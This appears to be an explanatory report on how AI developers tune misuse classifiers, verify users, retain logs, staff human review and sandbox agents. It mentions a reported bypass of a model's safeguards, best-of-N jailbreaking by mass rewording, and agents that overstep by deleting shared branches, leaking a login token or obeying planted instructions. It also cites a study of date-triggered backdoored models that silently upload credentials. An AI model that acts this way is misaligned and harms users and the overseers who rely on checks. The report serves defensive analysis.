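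AI researchers objected to another restriction, on work such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on June 10 that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access for his work "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that the restriction would hold back the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Much of the anger was about secrecy, because Anthropic had initially hidden this safeguard from users. The reaction is therefore an imperfect measure of how much people minded being blocked. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called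 its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. People with no interest in biology gained from the earlier release, and biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 were usually no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing. The argument is weaker for people whose ordinary programming work kept being interrupted. Anthropic also compared the broad boundary only with a delay. It could have released the model at once with a narrower boundary, but it rejected that option because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

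### Revisions from August to November

Anthropic released the revised biology classifier on August 6, about eight weeks after the launch, although it had suspended Fable for nearly three of those weeks. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic rewrote these rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

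Fable could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare professionals could use it for more clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The revision therefore helped patients, students and doctors much more than it helped research biologists, whom Anthropic plans to serve through verified access.

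Anthropic says it made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and also moved the boundary so that more requests got through. Only the first change can, by itself, reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate.

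The next revision came in September with Fable 5.1 and mostly concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first describes the result as 60% fewer false positives. It later gives a different measure, about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. The old rules blocked those searches on purpose, so allowing them is a policy change and doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been for vulnerability searches, permitting them would remove those 40, and the classifier would have to avoid only 20 of the other 60 to reach the reported reduction.

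The choice of baseline may also make the improvement look larger. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards. It had retrained a classifier in June after a reported bypass, and the retrained version flagged more harmless coding requests than the launch version. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that false positives were also below their level at launch. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable in cybersecurity, and the model's safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

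The September announcement also describes the August result more narrowly, as 85% fewer triggers on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In August, Anthropic had applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. If the narrower description is correct, total biology fallbacks probably fell by less than 85%, because research questions continued to trigger the classifier.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two subjects, about three-quarters of the blocks with Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity. If the September and November reductions applied to the same kind of traffic, cybersecurity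 blocks would now be at about 16% of their level before September.

Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, but none of the published reductions in blocking comes with a count of the harmful requests that now get through. In the invented example, a developer that moved its boundary from 5% to 1% could truthfully announce 80% fewer blocks while letting through 15 more of every 100 harmful requests. Tests in which experts try to break the safeguards provide some reassurance, and found no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. But these tests measure how hard it is to get past the classifiers on purpose, and a harmful request that resembles ordinary research may get through without a jailbreak.

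A developer could measure the effect of a revision by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic. Reviewers would then examine a random sample of the requests that only the old one would have blocked. If a sample of 3,000 contained no harmful requests, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the newly allowed requests were harmful. This takes far less work than sampling all unflagged traffic, because reviewers examine only requests whose treatment has changed. They would still miss harm that they couldn't recognise from the text.

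### Four categories of cybersecurity request

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the policy that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to follow. It divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware or ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until the company can limit access to known legitimate users |
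| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents, analysing how malware works | Allow, and treat most blocks as errors |

The policy depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders regularly use some of the same techniques, such as evading detection. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because the techniques can do so much damage and appear so often in real attacks. For high-risk dual-use requests, the only difference between legitimate work and crime may be the person's identity and authorisation, which a classifier can't verify.

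The rule on vulnerabilities depends on what other models can do. If many available models can find a flaw, blocking Fable from finding it gives little protection and prevents someone from fixing it. This is the same reasoning as counting only the harm a user could not have done without the model. The correct treatment of a request can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model. The rule must be hard to apply, since a classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

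Fable 5.1 replaced this with a simpler distinction. It can search for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but requests for scanning compiled programs, penetration testing and exploit writing still go to an Opus model. People who maintain software normally have its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The distinction is imperfect because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, but a classifier can apply it by looking at the input.

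The categories also clarify which blocks are mistakes. A system that blocks a penetration tester is following the policy, and one that blocks a harmless scan of a public website may be applying the safety margin. Blocking secure coding or incident response, which Suiche and Lee complained about, is an error by Anthropic's own standard. A single false positive rate can combine all three cases or leave some out, so a developer should report blocks by category.

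### What a flagged user gets

The right boundary also depends on what happens to a request that crosses it. The table compares four consequences now in use.

| Consequence | What a legitimate user loses | What a malicious user may still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer | Nothing from this request |
| Fallback | The better model's additional ability | Whatever the weaker model will provide |
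| Delay for another check | Time | A full answer, if the second check misses the harm |
| Paused chat | Time, until the user rewords the message or chooses another model | A chance to reword the request |

When the consequence of being flagged is milder, it makes sense to flag more requests. In the earlier calculation, a refusal cost a legitimate user $2, and blocking was worthwhile above a risk of 1 in 5,000. Suppose a fallback costs the user only 20 cents because the weaker model's answer is nearly as good. If the fallback still prevents all the harm, the threshold drops to 1 in 50,000. If the weaker model helps an attacker enough that the fallback prevents only half the harm, the threshold is 1 in 25,000. Sending 5% of requests to the weaker model costs legitimate users about as much in total as refusing 0.5% of requests.

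A fallback to a weaker model works best when that model can handle most legitimate requests but lacks the ability that makes the stronger one dangerous. A researcher who needs that ability gains almost nothing from the fallback. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Opus 4.8 completing the flagged cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The difference is about one in twelve of Mythos 5.1's successes, although some of it may be chance. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

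The weaker model must also remain safe enough to serve as the fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 needs biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is more capable than Opus 5. Flagged requests to Opus 5.5 on subjects such as virology go to Opus 5. A developer that keeps improving all its models therefore has to keep an older one available or handle flagged requests another way. Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning outright instead of switching to a fallback model.

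Product details can make a fallback more or less disruptive. In Anthropic's apps, a notice announces the switch and a label shows which model answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, and that the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead.

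Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get no automatic fallback unless they set one up. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a request was flagged, Anthropic's apps returned an answer from Opus, while the API returned a refusal. The same classifier error could therefore cause a slightly worse answer in the apps and a failed task in the API, which might justify different boundaries for the two.

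OpenAI's second check on some cybersecurity and biology requests delays answers. If the check took ten seconds, running it on 5% of a million requests would add about 139 hours of waiting in total, but legitimate users would lose an answer only if the second check was also wrong. In practice, some users would wait more than others. OpenAI says an account with many potentially risky requests may temporarily face the check on every request, whatever the subject.

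Another mild way to handle a flagged request is to give a partial answer, with general information but no actionable details. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 study of how users perceive guardrails, 480 people judged different responses to the same queries. Partial answers reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Users' actual motives made little difference to their reactions. Partial answers suit questions where general information is useful and only the details are dangerous, but they don't help a programmer who needs working code.

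To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer begins. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, including cybersecurity. The company says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges, so fewer legitimate users pay for wrongly blocked requests.

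### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request, usually because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Ordinary requests rarely cause such mistakes, so over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse, and each model is scored by how many it declines.

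OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 80,000 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. The researchers had a language model create them by rewriting harmful prompts, then used several models to remove any that were still harmful. They also included 600 harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In tests of 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Much of the apparent difference in safety between models may therefore come from where their developers set the boundary.

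FalseReject, a 2025 dataset by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, suggests that training can reduce the conflict between blocking harmful requests and answering legitimate ones. It pairs 16,000 suspicious-sounding prompts with responses that include reasoning about the context before the answer. Training on these examples substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making the models less safe overall. The safety result depends on which harmful prompts were used in testing, and the training can't help when a legitimate and a malicious user send the same words.

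Newer benchmarks address that problem by changing what counts as a correct response. In the middle tier of *BioTIER*, the same refusal can be right for a member of the public and wrong for a verified professional. *OpenSafeIntent* uses matched prompts, so a model that refuses or answers everything may do well on one version of a task but not on all of them.

Over-refusal scores don't predict how often a service will block its users. The test prompts are deliberately hard, so a model that refuses 20% of them might refuse far less than 1% of ordinary requests. Many tests also run the model without the classifiers used alongside it. Anthropic's system card reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but the company ran that test on Mythos 5.1. Fable users could still encounter frequent fallbacks even if the model itself almost never refused.

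To measure overblocking in a finished product, testers have to send requests through the same app or interface that customers use and record every refusal, fallback, delay and pause. They also have to check which model answered. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the answers could mistake a fallback for a response from Fable. Testing complete tasks from particular professions, with and without the safeguards, would show more clearly than an average over all traffic whose work the boundary disrupts.

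## Accounts, records and human review

A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, so a classifier that reads only the request can't tell them apart. Their accounts may still look different. One might belong to a registered company that tests its clients' networks, while the other might have been opened last week and already used to try forty versions of a blocked question. To use such differences, a developer has to find out who its users are, keep records of what they do, and have people examine the doubtful cases.

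### What an account's history adds

Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 accounts with ten requests each, and ten malicious accounts send all 100 harmful ones. As before, the check flags 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If flags are independent, a malicious account has about a 95% chance of getting at least four flags, and a harmless account has about a 0.1% chance. Reviewing every account with four or more flags would therefore catch nine or ten malicious accounts and include about 100 harmless ones. With the same classifier, about 8% of the reviewed accounts would be malicious, whereas only 0.12% of individual flagged requests are harmful.

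In practice, flags cluster by profession, as blocks do. Suppose 1,000 account holders work in security and the check flags half of their requests, while the overall rate stays at 5%. The same rule then picks out about 900 harmless accounts, more than 800 of them belonging to security workers, and precision drops to about 1%. If the developer could confirm that those 1,000 people were legitimate and handle them separately, precision among the remaining accounts would be about 12%.

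Banks combine identity checks with monitoring to detect money laundering. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) applies this approach to biology in three tiers. One verifies researchers through their institutions, one monitors what the model produces, and one monitors how each person uses it. Identity checks alone would miss a verified researcher who gradually turned to misuse. Monitoring might find that misuse, but without identity checks it might not show who was responsible.

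### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's verified access programme for cybersecurity on February 5, together with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default, and only those who frequently did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep that access.

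Users who triggered the monitors faced increasingly strict measures. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's programming tool, the company sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. After repeated flags, it sent all of the account's requests there until the user qualified for trusted access or the restriction expired. OpenAI also counted each account's strikes, sent some high-risk cases to human reviewers, and could suspend or ban a user.

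Some people discovered the switch themselves. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user wrote that the tool had suddenly slowed down on February 12 and that they had then found GPT-5.2 named in its logs. In a follow-up comment, the writer said the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's own forum, one user complained that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out and quoted the company's plan to add notices about rerouting. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* refers to dozens of reported false positives.

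These reports show that OpenAI wrongly restricted some legitimate users, but not how many, because a software fault may have caused some of the February cases and users who never noticed the switch couldn't report it. OpenAI had called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expected its monitors to flag some valuable work. The missing notices made each mistake worse, because users who didn't know about a restriction couldn't contest it.

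OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development and gives access to specialised cybersecurity models, but only organisations can apply. To get Blue, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and OpenAI may still turn them down. Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, so an independent researcher who passes every check still can't use that model with fewer refusals.

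Approval loosens the safeguards on only some of a user's work. Daybreak is off by default in Codex, and the user switches it on for work that needs it. OpenAI prohibits members from sharing their access with customers or other outsiders. *Request Daybreak Access* says the additional identity and professional information OpenAI requires is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", so OpenAI's other safeguards continue to run.

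Account-level measures can also affect people who have done nothing suspicious. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a business using the company's API can attach a separate identifier to each of its users. OpenAI can then cut off one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, so if one of a business's 10,000 customers attempts an attack, the other 9,999 could lose the service. The restriction lasts seven days, and the business can appeal if it needs access back sooner. When an account's recent activity triggers additional checks, OpenAI can apply them in both Codex and ChatGPT, and new risky activity extends the period.

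### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
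| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, in a review with the US government | 25 | None |

Each higher level allows more dangerous work and requires more evidence. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it does background checks, controls its testers' devices and limits their outgoing network connections. Some requests remain off limits at every level, including those for denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers will still block some permitted work.

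Access for biologists has developed more slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its Mythos-class models. In September, the consultancy IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). OpenAI also keeps its equivalent small. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to selected institutions with a service agreement, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before granting it.

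### Matching users to categories of knowledge

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed a general version of these programmes before either company introduced them. A classifier would assign the model's output to a category such as advanced virology, and the system would check whether the user had the credentials for that category. Everyday content would need no verification, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity would need confirmation from an institution. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests, whoever made them.

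This classifier, like OpenAI's topic classifier, would have to recognise only the subject of a request, not its purpose. A user can invent a reason for asking, but an employer's confirmation is harder to fake. When the classifier is unsure of the category, the system would continue answering and keep a more detailed record for later review.

Wybitul also proposes building the classifier into the model. During training, a small module would learn from examples in one risky category, and a gate would learn to switch the module on whenever the model needed that knowledge. The gate's activity would trigger the credential check. The design could add very little computation, and an attacker couldn't exploit a gap in ability between the model and a weaker monitor. Wybitul presents it as theoretical, and it would have to work in a large model before a developer could rely on it.

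Even a perfect classifier would not prevent all misuse. An institution can confirm that someone is a virologist, but not why they are asking a particular question. Verification reduces the share of harmful requests in a category by excluding most of the people who have no professional reason to ask about it. Someone can still misuse the model if they already work at a recognised laboratory or need only material below the threshold for verification.

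### Newcomers, privacy and stolen accounts

Verification favours people with established careers. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Otherwise, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent client work. These are reasonable signs of legitimacy, but a new firm has to compete for that client work against firms that already use the model. Wybitul lists unequal access among the drawbacks of his proposal, which would exclude independent researchers because it requires institutional confirmation.

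The way people buy a service can exclude them too. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user asked how to join for defensive work and was told that access through Cursor was available to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. Anthropic reduces some of these difficulties by letting individuals apply directly for Defense Access, giving organisations a lower level of access while they wait for a higher one, and accepting new applications a week after a rejection.

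Verified users also give up privacy. An individual applying to Anthropic must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. The company then requires members of the programme to accept data retention, though it exempts some organisations. Someone investigating a sensitive vulnerability therefore has to trust the developer with their identity and a record of their work.

Criminals may value a verified account more than an ordinary one because it gives them access to abilities that other users lack. Suppose a programme has 10,000 accounts that send equal numbers of requests, and a thief takes over one and uses it only for harm. Then 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful. In the earlier example, blocking was worthwhile above a risk of 1 in 5,000, so the programme could tolerate one such account but not three. For cyberattacks or biological weapons, the harm could be much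 greater and the tolerable number smaller.

Both companies have introduced measures against this. A physical security key makes it much harder to steal an account remotely, and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. Neither measure stops a legitimate owner from renting out access. Under OpenAI's contract terms, a customer must pay third-party claims arising from misuse of its approved credentials, without the usual limit on liability. That is a strong reason to guard an account, but a small firm might reasonably decide that it can't afford to join. OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that its identity-checking vendor may fail and that banned users may return under new names.

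### The suspension of June 2026

A developer can't apply a rule to only some users unless it can check which users the rule covers. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic had to restrict access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

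The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and the controls ended on June 30. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

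Existing identity checks wouldn't necessarily have helped. A driving licence can show who someone is without showing their citizenship, and a user's location is a poor substitute when the rule covers foreign nationals inside the country. A developer that expects to need such a rule would have to collect proof of citizenship beforehand, which would mean asking millions of people for documents it might never use. Without those documents, excluding everyone the order covered meant excluding all users.

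### Collecting everyone's data to find a few

A developer has to record an account's flags to count them. An attack may also include requests that no classifier flagged, and the developer doesn't know in advance which accounts' histories will matter. Targeting suspicious accounts therefore requires keeping every account's request history for a while.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 on June 9. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets through. Each attempt might look like a minor failure, but the attack is unmistakable when the attempts are viewed together. Espionage and data-extortion campaigns can also be hard to recognise until an automated system examines many requests together.

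The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. The analyst firm Forrester noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the new rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Anthropic said its staff couldn't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

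These protections didn't satisfy many regulated businesses. These businesses generally accepted the security argument, but storing data with Anthropic meant telling their customers about another data vendor, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material. Some also work under laws or professional duties that limit who may read legal advice, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports, so even careful review by Anthropic staff was a problem for them.

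In September, Anthropic announced a different design, developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the business, whose staff investigate.

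OpenAI had previewed a similar system on August 19. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI presented it as a way to avoid retaining business customers' data. OpenAI calls the system Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| | Anthropic's design | OpenAI's design |
|---|---|---|
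| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage with encryption keys that only the customer controls |
| What the developer's staff see | No human review by Anthropic is necessary | The type and severity of an alert, without the content |
| Who follows up a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff investigate, and OpenAI can use the alert to decide on enforcement |

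Both designs keep content from the developer's staff while letting automated systems search it for patterns. They suit cases where the customer is a victim, such as when a thief uses a bank's credentials. The bank wants to catch the thief, and its staff know which activity is normal. If the customer itself is malicious, the alert may only warn it. OpenAI can still act in that case, but its staff must decide using only a category and a severity score unless the customer chooses to share the conversation.

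According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank probably has a suitable team, but a small company may let alerts go unread. Keeping each customer's records separately could also make it harder to find an attack spread across several customers. Neither company explained in its announcement how its system would handle that.

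How long records are kept limits what any of these systems can find. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular and hasn't disclosed the length of the new rolling window. If someone spread ten steps of an attack evenly over a year, no 30-day window would contain more than one. Longer storage would expose such slow attacks, but would also leave more private material for an intruder to steal or a court to demand.

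Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave up some of this protection by offering eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the models whose abilities had prompted it to keep records. It planned to introduce the system in phases, starting in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI has no history to examine when an API customer has zero data retention. For these customers, it blocks individual requests that look suspicious, in addition to restricting accounts that exceed its thresholds. Customers with more privacy may therefore have more individual requests wrongly blocked. For GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI classifies as a critical cybersecurity risk, projects with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing.

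### How many reviewers it would take

Even with good records, someone has to decide whether a suspicious pattern is an attack or a legitimate project. Suppose the million requests arrive every day and a reviewer takes one minute to read each one. Reviewers read for six hours a day, five days a week, while the service runs all seven days. Each reviewer reads 360 requests per shift, and the service needs 1.4 reviewers to cover each daily shift throughout the week.

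The next table compares what reviewers could be asked to read. The third row covers the requests that the earlier cascade stopped, 54 of them harmful and about 500 harmless. It allows ten minutes for each request so that reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation.

| What people read each day | Requests | Harmful requests among them | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1,000,000 | 100 | 3,889 |
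| Everything the first check flags | 50,000 | 60 | 194 |
| Everything both stages flag, at ten minutes each | 554 | 54 | 22 |
| A random 1% of unflagged requests | 9,500 | 0.4 | 37 |

Reading every request would take 20 times as many people as reading only those the first check flags, and reviewers would see 40 more harmful requests. Adding the second classifier cuts the staff needed by another factor of nine, even if reviewers spend ten times as long on each request, and they still see 54 of the 60 harmful requests that the first check flags. For most services, human review makes sense only after automated checks have removed most of the traffic.

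The random sample is meant to measure what triage misses. It is a poor way to catch attackers, since reviewers would read it for two or three days on average before finding one harmful request. The sample takes up a smaller share of the review work as a service grows. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 22,000 people to review what both stages flag. A sample of 60,000 unflagged requests supports the same upper bound on risk at either size, and the 37 reviewers would finish it in about a week.

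A shortage of reviewers also causes delay. If the first check produced 50,000 flags a day and staff could read only 40,000, the backlog would reach 70,000 after a week, and a new flag would wait almost two days if reviewers worked through the queue in order. OpenAI's system card lists this as a remaining risk, because large numbers of false alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Sorting the queue by estimated risk can reduce the delay for the worst cases.

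### The square-root rule

A developer who can check only some accounts can waste effort by checking them in proportion to their risk. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, a 2009 paper by the computational scientist William Press, shows this for choosing people for additional security screening, for example at airports.

Suppose exactly one of 100,000 accounts is malicious, and account *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of being the one. Reviewers repeatedly pick an account at random, choosing account *i* with probability *qᵢ* each time, and don't remember which accounts they have already checked. If account *i* is the malicious one, they need 1/*qᵢ* checks on average to reach it. The expected number of checks is therefore

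the sum of *pᵢ* ÷ *qᵢ* over all accounts.

If every account has the same chance of a check, *qᵢ* is 1/100,000 and the expected number of checks is 100,000. If the chance is proportional to risk, *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*, so each account contributes 1 to the sum and the expected number is again 100,000. Proportional checking finds a high-risk attacker sooner, but repeated checks of high-risk innocent people cancel out the time saved.

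The sum is smallest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*. Increasing *qᵢ* reduces the sum at a rate of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*². If that rate were higher for one account than for another, moving some checks to the first account would reduce the sum. At the best allocation, the rate is therefore the same for all accounts, so *qᵢ*² is proportional to *pᵢ*.

Suppose 5,000 of the accounts are flagged, with a 60% chance that the malicious one is among them. A flagged account is then about 28 times as likely to be malicious as an unflagged one, but reviewers should check it only about five times as often. The expected number of checks falls to about 62,000. Flagged accounts receive 22% of the checks, compared with 60% under proportional checking.

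The result assumes that the risk estimates are right, that attackers can't lower their own scores, and that a check is equally likely to expose any malicious account it reaches. Most importantly, it assumes that reviewers keep no list of the accounts they have already checked. If they checked each account once, starting with the flagged ones, they would need only about 22,500 checks on average. A developer that keeps records can usually avoid repeat checks within a single round of reviews.

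The square-root rule fits continuing surveillance better. A review covers only an account's past activity, and a thief could take over the account the next day, so reviewers have to keep returning to accounts they have already cleared. The sum then measures the average delay before they reach a malicious account, and the rule minimizes that delay. The rule doesn't apply to single requests that reviewers read once. A developer with a fixed number of those reviews does best to start with the requests where a review is likely to prevent the most harm.

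### Tired reviewers and rare cases

The staffing figures assume that reviewers stay equally alert, which is difficult when people watch for something rare for a long time. Norman Mackworth tested this in the 1940s, after concerns about radar operators who missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he describes people watching a pointer that moved in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

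People miss targets more often when they are rare, even apart from the effects of fatigue. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

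Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added a set of mammograms to the normal work of a breast-screening service, where fewer than 1% of cases were cancers. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in that set, but only about 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers.

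These experiments used images, so the percentages may not carry over to people reading conversations, but the direction of the effect probably does. AI misuse can also be much rarer than anything in the tool experiment. In the example, one in 10,000 of all requests is harmful, compared with one in 833 of those the first check flags and almost one in ten of those left after the second classifier. A cascade therefore gives reviewers less to read and shows them harmful cases often enough that they keep expecting one.

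Practice can help when real cases are scarce. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets if they regularly did short sessions in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. A developer could give its reviewers similar sessions with known harmful requests. Half an hour of practice in each six-hour reading shift would raise the staff needed to review the first check's flags from 194 to about 212.

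## Sandboxes and permission checks for AI agents

Reviewing requests and accounts can expose a user who means harm, but an AI agent can also do damage while carrying out an honest request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions) of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster.

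### Why the request is a poor guide

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, for example getting past an obstacle with a login it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource it mistook for its own. It may obey a malicious instruction in a file or web page. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see. The user's request could be the same in all four cases.

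In an extreme example, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) trained models to work normally until the system date reached a chosen year, and then to add a command that uploaded the user's credentials. Once the date arrived, the models did this on at least 99.6% of requests, and their replies almost never mentioned it. The requests were the same before and after that date, so sorting them by risk would not have helped.

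For agents, it makes more sense to apply safeguards to actions than to requests, because one request can lead to hundreds of actions and small risks add up. If each task takes 200 actions and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, about one task in 50 will cause some.

### What a sandbox restricts

Anthropic argued in October 2025 that a sandbox must limit both file access and network access. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any secret files it can read, and without file limits, it could change the system to get around the network limits. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces both limits, including on any program the agent starts.

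Developers can protect credentials by keeping them outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on the web, a separate service holds the user's login for the code repository, so the agent never has the login and can't leak it. The service checks each operation, for instance that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch, before adding the login.

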